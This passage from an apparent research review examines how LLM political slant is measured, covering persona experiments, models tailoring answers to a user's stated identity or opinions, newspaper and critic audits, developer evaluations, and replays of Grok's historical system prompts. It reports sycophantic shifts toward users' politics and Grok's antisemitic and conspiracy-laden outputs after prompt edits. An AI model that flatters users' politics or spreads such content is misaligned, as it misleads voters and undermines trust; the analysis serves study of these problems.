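Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the Republican asker (r = 0.80), which they call the signature of a model adapting to its audience. They reason that a model with firm left-wing views should resist such a cue. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A model that starts further left also has more room to move right. If one model starts at −3 and another at −1, and the cue takes both to +1, the first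 has moved four points and the second only two.

The same arithmetic weakens their case against a simpler explanation, that the models treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that pure instruction-following would produce the opposite correlation. But it could also produce the correlation they found, because if all the models followed the supposed request equally well, they would finish in about the same place, and those that started furthest left would have moved most. A milder version of the experiment supports their view better. In it, the asker claimed to be studying policy attitudes at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. The asker didn't ask for "your view" in either introduction, yet a smaller version of the same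 asymmetry appeared.

Whatever the mechanism, the experiment shows that a model's default score poorly predicts the answers it will give a self-declared conservative. It also confirms that the default slant exists, because every model showed it on every instrument. Neither result identifies a cause in training. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that training on human ratings encourages sycophancy, since raters tend to prefer agreement, but they tested only finished models.

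### Giving the model a political role

Telling the model what to believe can shift its answers much more. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 personas for the system prompt. Each persona used up to 250 words, with phrases such as "You believe...", to push the model toward the economic left, the economic right, social authority or social liberty at one of three strengths. Seven models answered a 70-item questionnaire ten times under each persona and ten times with none, for a total of 63,700 responses.

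Personas accounted for 88% of the variance (η²) in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. This looks like the reverse of what Sakhawat and colleagues found. When they changed only the opening sentence of a questionnaire, the choice of model accounted for at least 90% of the variance on most axes.

The two results are compatible. The invented example of models A and B shows why. Model A scored −4 on average and model B −1, and three wordings moved both by a point at most. Now replace the wordings with a left-wing persona that moves each model by −6, no persona, and a right-wing persona that moves each by +6:

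| | Left-wing persona | No persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −10 | −4 | +2 |
| Model B | −7 | −1 | +5 |
| Gap | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The overall average is still −2.5, and the variation due to the model is still 13.5. But the personas add 144, where the wordings added 4, so the total rises from 17.5 to 157.5. The model's share falls from 77% to 9%, even though the gap between the models is still 3 points. If the personas were half as strong, moving the scores by 3 points each way, the model's share would be 27%. The share depends heavily on how far apart the experimenter chose to place the prompts.

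Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the large share for personas is "partly by construction", since they designed the personas to cover the political range. They maintain that the small share for models is a real finding, because a model that didn't follow the personas would have stood out. The experiment does show that all seven models followed them. But weaker personas would have raised the models' share without any change in the models, so a share of under 3% doesn't mean that the differences between models are unimportant. Someone who uses a chatbot without a persona encounters those differences in full.

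Real models also respond to personas less uniformly than A and B do. The interaction between persona and model accounted for 8.4% of the variation on the economic axis and 5.1% on the other axis, several times as much as the model alone. On scales from 0 to 100, personas moved Kimi K2 by an average of 33 points and DeepSeek's model by 24. The result of comparing two models could therefore depend on the persona.

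Part of the movement came from models taking sides on questions where they would otherwise have stayed neutral. With no persona, they chose the neutral option for an average of 38% of questions, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen 3.6 Max. Under the most extreme left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%. Two models can therefore score close to the centre by default for different reasons, one because it mostly answers "neutral" and the other because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out.

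The personas also help to interpret the asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved models 52 points on average, and the strongest left-wing one moved them 38. The models moved further right because six of the seven started on the left. They still ended up closer to the left-wing extreme under the left-wing persona (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing extreme under the right-wing one (11.5 points). A larger rightward shift therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is more sycophantic toward conservatives.

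A role can affect a model's political answers without mentioning politics. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the Political Compass Test while they impersonated each of 200,000 invented people, with no political label added to the descriptions. According to Bućan and colleagues, the larger models' answers in that study covered more of the compass. A company could therefore change its chatbot's political answers unintentionally by giving it a personality.

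Some attempts to assign a role barely change a model's answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) gave models short system-prompt instructions, such as to answer from a left-wing or right-wing ideology, and then asked 100 yes-or-no questions about economic freedom and 100 about personal freedom. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their answers, even when the researchers added a list of nine policy positions. The main exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 model. The researchers then removed the instructions and put four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message. This shifted the models' answers more, mostly on economics, and adding more examples increased the effect.

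Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. A model that had adopted a political position should have switched its answers to keep the same politics. In most models, the political shift changed direction instead. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training. Or the examples may have changed how readily the models said "yes", which the scoring then counted as a political shift. The Gemma and GPT-5 models kept the expected direction, so there is better reason to treat their shifts as political.

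### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A user who says "I am a conservative" tells the model which group they belong to and implies what they think. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They had 13 models comment on short news items about policy disputes. Some prompts added a profile of the user, some a first-person opinion on the item, some both, and some neither. Three other language models then rated the slant of each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

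All 13 models moved toward the politics of the profile when the user had expressed no opinion. Each profile described one of nine voter groups defined by Pew, including the group's politics, so the models had little to infer. The prompt also told the model it was writing for a user with this background, which may have led it to tailor the comment.

The models most responsive to a profile were often the least responsive to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Changing the profile from left-wing to right-wing moved Kimi K2.5 by 15.8 points, but changing the opinion in the same way moved it 5.2 points in the opposite direction. Llama 3.3 moved 4.6 points for the profile and 10.3 for the opinion. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed most of Kimi's sycophancy. With 13 models, the exact ranking is uncertain, but the contrast between Kimi and Llama is large.

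Giving the models both a user's profile and the user's opinion moved their answers less than the sum of the two separate effects. When the two conflicted, the answers sometimes moved toward the profile. After a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost seven points to the right. That shift is unexpected if the models were adjusting their answers to please the user, who had just expressed the opposite view. The judges agreed less in this part of the experiment, so the sizes are approximate.

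Fu and colleagues also tested five models with combinations of a persona for the model and a profile and opinions for the user. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in the comments' position on the political scale, but for no more than 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's cues moved them. This suggests that the persona mostly set the starting position and the user's cues shifted the comments from there.

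Claims that attribute a model's slant to its developer can go wrong if they ignore how the asker's identity affects the model's answers. Suppose a company retrains a model to be less sycophantic. On a scale where lower scores are further left, the old version scored −1 for an anonymous asker and +1 for a conservative one, and the new version scores −1 for both. A tester who asks anonymously finds no political effect, while a conservative user finds that the model has moved two points to the left. Both are correct about the prompts they used, and the company may have had no political aim. Anyone who claims that a developer's choice moved a model left or right therefore needs to specify for which askers.

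Users can also signal their politics through vocabulary. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the language of opposing camps, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9% of the pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. Such terms carry different assumptions as well as different associations, so the two versions were not exact paraphrases. This sensitivity to wording may partly explain why people with opposing politics report different experiences of the same chatbot.

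The same researchers attached invented biographies to survey questions, varying the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had the largest effect. In the open-weight models, it accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors, while no other characteristic accounted for more than 2%. On a five-point scale, these models' answers to liberals and to conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points. The gap was smaller in two newer closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.61) and GPT-6 Luna (0.68). The researchers excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this analysis because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts and failed more often when the user was conservative.

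The small effects of race, age and education suggest that models don't infer much about a user's politics from demographics alone, at least in multiple-choice answers. Politically loaded terms and premises also produced an asymmetry opposite to the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording from the side liberals tend to favour moved answers 0.74 points, while wording from the other side moved them 0.23. The two experiments changed different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but it would be wrong to conclude that models generally shift more easily to the right.

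### From stated identities to real accounts

People rarely state their party before asking a chatbot a question. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to simulate users with political personas, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok but never stated their ideology. The chatbots still tailored their answers to the politics that the conversation suggested. This is closer to ordinary use than a prompt that declares the user's politics in one sentence, although a model playing a partisan may give stronger hints than a person would.

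The memory audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project used real people's ChatGPT accounts instead of simulated users. Its 160 participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most. Participants told the researchers their party and ideology, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT, so any information ChatGPT had about their politics had to come from their accounts.

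In the preliminary results, memory shifted answers slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. When changes in either direction were counted, an answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. That is about 0.1 points on the judging models' scale, which runs from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Both effects were statistically significant.

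Individual answers could change much more. With memory off, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. A Republican in Ohio who asked about the Senate race and cared most about prescription drug costs got −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and they are not typical. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

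These shifts look tiny compared with those in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, although the two scales can't be converted into each other. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the asker's party in every prompt, whereas a person's chat history may contain little about politics. Their models had to choose an option on a divisive question, while ChatGPT could write a long answer, often about matters of fact. They also used the developer interface with no system prompt, but the Princeton participants used the consumer product, with OpenAI's own instructions in place. Törnberg and Schimmel's result is therefore better evidence of how far a model's answers can shift, while the Princeton result better shows how far memory shifted them for these users.

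Even the Princeton comparison doesn't include a fully anonymous user. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, models often have access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even when memory is off. Comparing answers with memory on and off would not reveal any effect of these details, because the model could have them in both settings.

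## Audits of written answers from current chatbots

People who ask a chatbot about politics usually get prose, which can present both sides, favour one, or do both at once. Several auditors scored such writing from current models in 2026, and their results appear to conflict. In one test, an OpenAI model argued only for the left in four out of five answers, while OpenAI estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses show any political bias. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the auditors asked for and what they counted.

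### Thirty questions in thirty words

For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put 30 political questions to six models through their developer interfaces. The questions came from the Stanford and Dartmouth study in which Americans rated chatbots' answers. A system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and told the models not to use the first person, add a title or mention the prompt's details. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

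OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder lists the shares for the other models as 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini covered both sides in all its other answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

With 30 questions, each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by only one answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22. When Schaul asked every question five times and had another model sort the replies, the shares stayed about the same. Chance variation between runs therefore doesn't explain the large differences, though repeating the same questions can't show how the models would answer others.

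The 30-word limit leaves little room for two arguments, which may explain why so many answers were one-sided, but it doesn't explain why 24 of GPT-5.5's 25 one-sided answers leaned left. Gemini also fit both sides into the same space, so the limit affects some models much more than others.

Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's public stance, and The Decoder treats this one match as a sign that someone deliberately intervened. That is possible, but the match is weak evidence, because Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, and across 30 questions some of them would probably coincide with its owner's views anyway.

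Google told the Post that it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude generally has more space to add context. Anyone with access to the models can check whether the extra space matters by rerunning the test without the word limit.

### Removing the instructions

A critic of the Post's method repeated the original test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then dropped the word limit, and then dropped the whole system prompt. In the last step, the critic also excluded questions built around a fringe position, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

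The table gives the share of answers that presented only left-leaning arguments:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% | 36.7 |
| The Post's prompt, repeated | similar to the Post's | 38.0% | |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% | 45.3 |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% | 24.7 |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% | 15.8 |

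Dropping the word limit and then also the system prompt, while keeping the same 30 questions, cut GPT-5.5's left-only share by more than half and Claude's by about three quarters. The Post's system prompt had a large effect on this share even though it contained no political instructions.

The last row uses the same answers as the row above it, minus those to the excluded questions, so the difference between the rows doesn't reflect a change in the models' behavior. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the exclusion (30 questions, each asked five times) and 95 after it. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers, 15 of them to the remaining questions. The other 36 were among the 55 excluded answers, or 65% of them. The same calculation for Claude gives 14 of 55, or 25%, so the excluded questions had raised both models' scores considerably.

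Excluding some of the questions makes sense. Most Republicans, for example, don't want the United States to conquer territory for resources, so an answer opposing conquest is poor evidence of a left-wing slant. But the rule removed more than a third of the questions, and the critic chose it after the Post had published its results. A threshold of 20% or 40% might have produced a different figure. GPT-5.5's figure is 15.8% on questions that divide the two parties and 34.0% on the Post's full list.

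GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude in every condition, but the gap ranged from 16 to 45 points. This is an interaction between model and prompt, like the one in the invented example with models A and B. Whether the difference grew or shrank also depends on how it is measured. GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 1.8 times as often as Claude in the Post's result and 3.7 times as often without the system prompt, although the gap in points was smaller without it. These results give good support to the claim that GPT-5.5 is more one-sided than Claude, but anyone stating how much more needs to name the prompt.

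The critic also ran an ablation, removing one sentence of the system prompt at a time to see how much the result depended on it. The word limit had the largest effect, followed by "Do not give the essay a title", which appeared to matter more than the instruction about reading level. A title has no obvious connection with politics, but the sentence also tells the model that it is writing an essay, and essays often argue for one side. The critic then tried close paraphrases without the word "essay", and the results again seemed to support this explanation.

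The evidence that the word "essay" had an effect is much weaker than the evidence for the word limit, because the differences fell within the margin of error. If each version of the prompt produced 150 independent answers, a share near 50% would have a margin of about 8 points either way, and the difference between two such shares would have a margin of about 11, so one version could easily score five points above another by chance.

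The critic's working hypothesis is that models acquire a modest centre-left inclination in training and that the Post's instructions made it harder for them to correct it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that short essays tend to take a side and the models take the one they would have favoured anyway. Both explanations assume the models already had an inclination, and the ablation can't show where it came from.

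### Presenting both sides but favouring one

The Post's categories record whether an argument appears in an answer, but a model can mention a conservative argument only to dismiss it. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers by stricter criteria. By the first, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5% showed a preference for the left, and all of those answers seriously considered the other side.

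Loaded questions could distort even this measure. One of the Post's questions asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Many conservatives would defend academic freedom, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily leaning left. A second criterion was the overall leaning of each answer, based on its evidence, framing and final recommendation. On this criterion, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were rated at least somewhat left of centre, including 10.5% that were solidly left. Claude's answers were rated 81.1% even-handed and 15.8% centre-left.

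GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions were left-only 16% of the time and left of centre 67% of the time. The 16% figure may matter more to someone who wants to learn the arguments on both sides, and the 67% figure to someone worried that a chatbot will nudge voters.

The second figure also relies more heavily on the judges. When the critic asked only whether an answer was left, right or both, GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched 178 of the Post's 180, and a blind check by hand confirmed all 30 labels in the sample. Deciding whether an answer is "somewhat left of centre", though, depends on where a judge places the centre, and these judges are themselves OpenAI and Anthropic products.

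### Candidates and the sources behind them

Unlike the Post's test, Convovo's midterm test required the chatbots to pick a candidate. GPT chose Democrats in 97% of its major-party picks and Grok chose Republicans in 92%, often against the politics of the district. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's report on the test.

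Web search was on, so the researchers could also see what the models looked up. Grok's results included the social network X in 41% of answers, and nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia appeared alongside the conservative voter guide and campaign site. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) points out that several of GPT's sources have content partnerships with OpenAI. If those deals make certain outlets more prominent in search, they could unintentionally affect the political slant of GPT's answers, but Convovo didn't test this.

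GPT also looked up positions on healthcare and abortion more often, while Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes didn't search for the Republican at all. Tapan Parikh, who led the research, suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify a lean they already had.

Parikh later reran 30 races without search, at TechCrunch's request. Given the candidates' names, GPT picked the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one and nobody in five. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, and that Grok's comes from its search pattern.

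The conclusion about GPT is reasonable but limited. GPT's lean persisted without search, so search results can't fully explain it. But everything a model learns ends up in its weights, whether it comes from web text, human raters or a deliberate attempt to change its politics, so tracing the lean to the weights doesn't show which of these produced it.

The conclusion about Grok is weaker. Without search, Grok mostly stopped choosing, and its three picks are too few to show a preference. Grok also chose its own search terms, so a political lean in its weights could have affected its picks through those terms. Each request to Grok also contained extra text that the researchers couldn't see, about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) according to 林, which could have included instructions about searching. A better test would give both models the same fixed set of web pages. If Grok still picked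 Republicans and GPT still picked Democrats, differences in their sources couldn't be the reason.

Grok doesn't always favour conservative sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when answering voters' questions about the 2026 Senate races. They found that Grok drew heavily on The New York Times. Grok's result in Convovo's test may therefore be partly due to the test's requirement to give a name.

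Search can also push rival companies' models in the same direction. In the last week before Japan's general election in February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI which of eleven parties a fictional voter should support, varying the voter's gender, region and policy views across 36,300 observations. The models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party, according to Stanford's institute for international studies. The researchers attribute this to the information that AI systems can access. It is unlikely that three American companies, including Musk's, all decided to support Japanese communists.

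OpenAI's objection to the use of a developer interface is weaker for products that other companies build on that interface. A company that builds a voting guide on it may get the recommendations Convovo recorded, even if ChatGPT refuses to give them.

### Swedish essays and simulated conversations

The Swedish election study by Bruinsma and colleagues asked six models for the kinds of writing people might want help with, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. It gave each model 77 writing tasks on each of 107 issues, for a total of 49,434 combinations. The study collected just over 148,000 texts, which works out to three per combination. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral toward the proposal.

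Chalmers University of Technology reports that the models mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. It also reports that GPT stood out for its neutral and balanced texts, and that Grok departed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. In the Post's test, by contrast, GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model. The Swedish study used a version called GPT Chat Latest, so the two tests may have used different GPT models. But both included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which argued only for the left in 70% of its answers in the Post's test and was not an outlier in the Swedish study.

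The two tests differed in language, issues, political centre and tasks. When the Swedish prompts told a model to argue for or against a proposal, it largely complied, so an average over 77 tasks depends partly on how many of them ask for a particular side. Even for the same model, a 30-word answer about Citizens United, the US Supreme Court ruling on corporate election spending, doesn't measure the same tendency as a set of Swedish essays on taxes.

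Grok's departures on three subjects did not produce a distinct overall preference for any one party, so anyone who suspects a developer of steering its model on immigration should check the immigration results separately.

The texts in the Swedish study answered isolated requests, whereas people often discuss politics over several messages. The Financial Times tested such conversations with simulated users who talked to chatbots about 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. As Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports, Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left by similar amounts. Chatbots that steered toward the centre-left moved most simulated users slightly left, but moved those who started on the far left toward the centre.

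Most surprisingly, Gemini was far more balanced than GPT in the Post's test, yet it shifted simulated users' opinions about as much in conversation. The tests may have used different versions of Gemini. Gemini may also present both sides but make one sound more convincing, as the critic found in many of GPT-5.5's answers when rescoring them. The simulated users are also language models, and their stated opinions may shift more easily than people's do, or for different reasons.

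### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has one neutral prompt, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative and two emotionally charged. In the neutral prompt about the border, for instance, the user asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal prompt the user calls border policy racist, and in the charged conservative one the user says the country is being invaded.

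A second model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

The grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Even OpenAI's own reference answers don't score zero. In October 2025, OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said that the GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts had more effect than charged conservative ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with politically loaded wording.

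These scores measure how much bias the grader finds but not its direction. An answer that dismisses a conservative user counts the same as one that dismisses a liberal user. OpenAI could halve its score while every remaining fault favoured the same side, so a lower score doesn't show that a model has become less left-leaning or less right-leaning. OpenAI says it built the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them, and a model trained against a particular grader may improve more by that grader's standards than by its users'.

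OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Post's 80% because its denominator includes all ChatGPT responses, and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones. That would still be a low rate, and unlike the Post's result, it reflects the questions people really ask. However, OpenAI's test leaves out web search, which made a large difference to Grok in Convovo's experiment.

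Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of higher taxes on the rich and another against them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports whether the two answers are equally good (even-handedness), whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and whether the model refuses. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few cursory lines for the other would score poorly on even-handedness, even if each answer looked acceptable alone.

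The paired design compares the model's treatment of one side with its treatment of the other, so it doesn't require deciding where the political centre lies. But it doesn't capture what the model does when nobody requests a side. A model could write equally good essays for and against higher taxes, then recommend higher taxes whenever a user asks a neutral question. The Post's test would detect that habit, which the paired test could miss.

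The choice of grader also affects the results. When Anthropic compared gradings by Claude and GPT-5, Claude judged the treatment uneven in some pairs of answers where GPT-5 did not. Anthropic suggests that Claude gives more weight to whether the two answers match in substance and quality of presentation. Both models graded the same answers, so the disagreement comes entirely from the grading. Anthropic has published the test's code, which lets outsiders repeat it with a grader from neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

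### What realistic prompts add

Audits with realistic prompts help most with the second step of an attribution claim, showing that a slant holds across a declared set of prompts. Comparing these audits shows how much a slant can change with the kind of request. Some comparisons between companies are also more credible because they held across different prompts or tasks. GPT-5.5 remained more one-sided than Claude through several changes to the prompt, and Grok differed from its rivals in Swedish essays, American voting advice and simulated conversations.

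Some of the audits do establish causes. The critic compared the same model with and without a word limit, and the limit clearly made its answers more one-sided. But the Post's reporter, not OpenAI, wrote that limit. None of these audits compared a model with and without one of its developer's training choices.

The critic suggests several possible causes, including deference to expert consensus, a worldwide customer base, training to avoid harm, and the blind spots of a mostly liberal workforce. Efforts to prevent bigotry may also make models wary of ordinary conservative views, because the two often appear together in online text. Any of these could produce a centre-left lean in GPT-5.5, and the table of left-only shares would look the same in each case. Several are developer choices, but only some of those would have a political aim.

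Gemini's balance under the 30-word limit shows that a large commercial model doesn't have to give one-sided answers to such questions. Google must have done something differently from OpenAI, either in training or in the instructions that accompany each request. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that a prompt can make many models take a more neutral stance that more users trust. A few lines of hidden instructions could therefore produce a difference that outside observers might attribute to training.

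## Replaying a developer's system prompts

A replay uses the developer's own instructions, unlike the audits of written answers, where the testers wrote the instructions that changed the results. The tester keeps the model fixed, gives it the system prompts that the developer used on different dates, and asks the same questions under each one. The developer's choice, C in the notation used earlier, is here an edit to the system prompt. Outsiders can observe the slant with and without the edit, because anyone who has both prompts can give either one to the same model.

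An edit to a system prompt may have no effect. Bućan and colleagues shifted all seven of their models with long political personas, but Bianchi and colleagues found that short political instructions hardly changed most models' answers. To find out whether a few lines from a developer shifted a particular chatbot, someone has to test that chatbot with and without them.

### Grok's prompts from May to July 2025

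The New York Times published such a replay, using Grok, in September 2025. The reporters could do it because xAI, which later became SpaceXAI, had started publishing Grok's prompts after a scandal in May. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to posts about baseball and a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide*. The company restored the old prompt and promised to let the public review "every prompt change that we make to Grok" on the code-sharing site GitHub, IT-Online reports.

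Even without a replay, there is little doubt that this edit caused those answers. Replies about baseball don't normally mention South African farmers, and Grok stopped mentioning them after xAI removed the instruction. The intention is harder to establish. Whoever made the edit presumably wanted the political result, but xAI says the change violated its policies.

xAI itself made the later edits. The table is based on The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, which both summarise the Times's analysis.

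| Version | State of the prompt | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | xAI had removed the "white genocide" edit | Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| July 6 | xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
| July 8 | xAI withdrew that instruction after Grok praised Hitler | Answers moved sharply left, and Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
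| July 11 | xAI told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Answers moved right again, and Grok recognised only two genders |

On July 15, xAI put the "politically incorrect" instruction back.

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the early July edit to Monday, July 7, a day later than the Times does. It also reports that xAI had told Grok two months earlier not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In the July edit, xAI went further and told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The replay therefore compared a sceptical prompt with a more sceptical one, rather than starting from a neutral prompt.

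### What moved and by how much

The Times reporters sent 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through xAI's developer interface with each historical prompt in place. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. On about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers had moved left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder describes the social answers as "still" leaning left, which is a weaker claim than the Times's because an answer can lean left even after moving right.

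A questionnaire with mostly social questions could therefore have shown the same edits pushing Grok to the left.

The count of questions whose answers moved right is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 23 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, which fits the published description. If each of those 37 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. But the reporters asked the questions repeatedly, as Heise notes. *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (Here & Now, 2025) reports that they collected thousands of answers. Repetition makes each question's average more precise, so a tester can check whether the average moved more between prompts than it does between runs under the same prompt. Chance would also be unlikely to produce the division between economic and social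 questions, or the sharp swing left and back within days.

The Times also tested a version that xAI sold to businesses without the editorial instructions. The Decoder reports that this "Unprompted Grok" gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, and concludes that the public Grok's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. That conclusion is mostly sound for the prompt, because xAI wrote the instructions, their content was political, and removing them changed the answers. The replay shows that prompt edits alone could change many of Grok's answers, although Brookings had judged fine-tuning the most likely cause of its shift in 2025.

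The leftward movement is harder to call deliberate, since Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke". eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control". The replay also can't explain the answers Grok gave without any of these instructions, because those answers depend on its training.

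### Whether the replay matched the Grok on X

The replay used the developer interface, but the public argument was about the Grok that answers people on X, which may have run on a different model. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, in the middle of the sequence of prompts. If the reporters used one model throughout, the differences between versions came from the prompts, but users on X may also have experienced a change of model. If the reporters switched models partway through, their results combine the effects of the prompts and the model.

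In an invented example, the bot on X scores −2 in May and +1 in July, a move of three points to the right. A tester runs the May and July prompts on one fixed model and gets −2 and 0. On that model, the prompt edits account for two of the three points, and something else, perhaps new weights, accounts for the third. A newer model might react more strongly to the same edits, so a complete test would run both prompts on the old and new models. Grok's replies on X are public and dated, so testers can also check whether a replayed version gives the answers Grok gave at the time, although X appears to have deleted many replies from the May episode.

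A replay also needs the whole prompt, and xAI had not published all of it. After the antisemitic posts of July 8, in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the company ran ablations to find the lines responsible. It blamed three:

- one telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct
- one telling it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
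- one telling it to reply "just like a human"

xAI attributed the episode to an update that had introduced "deprecated code", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison searched the history of the public repository and found that the first line had never been in it. Willison had earlier guessed that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were to blame. Replaying the published prompts would have tested that guess and missed the lines that xAI identified.

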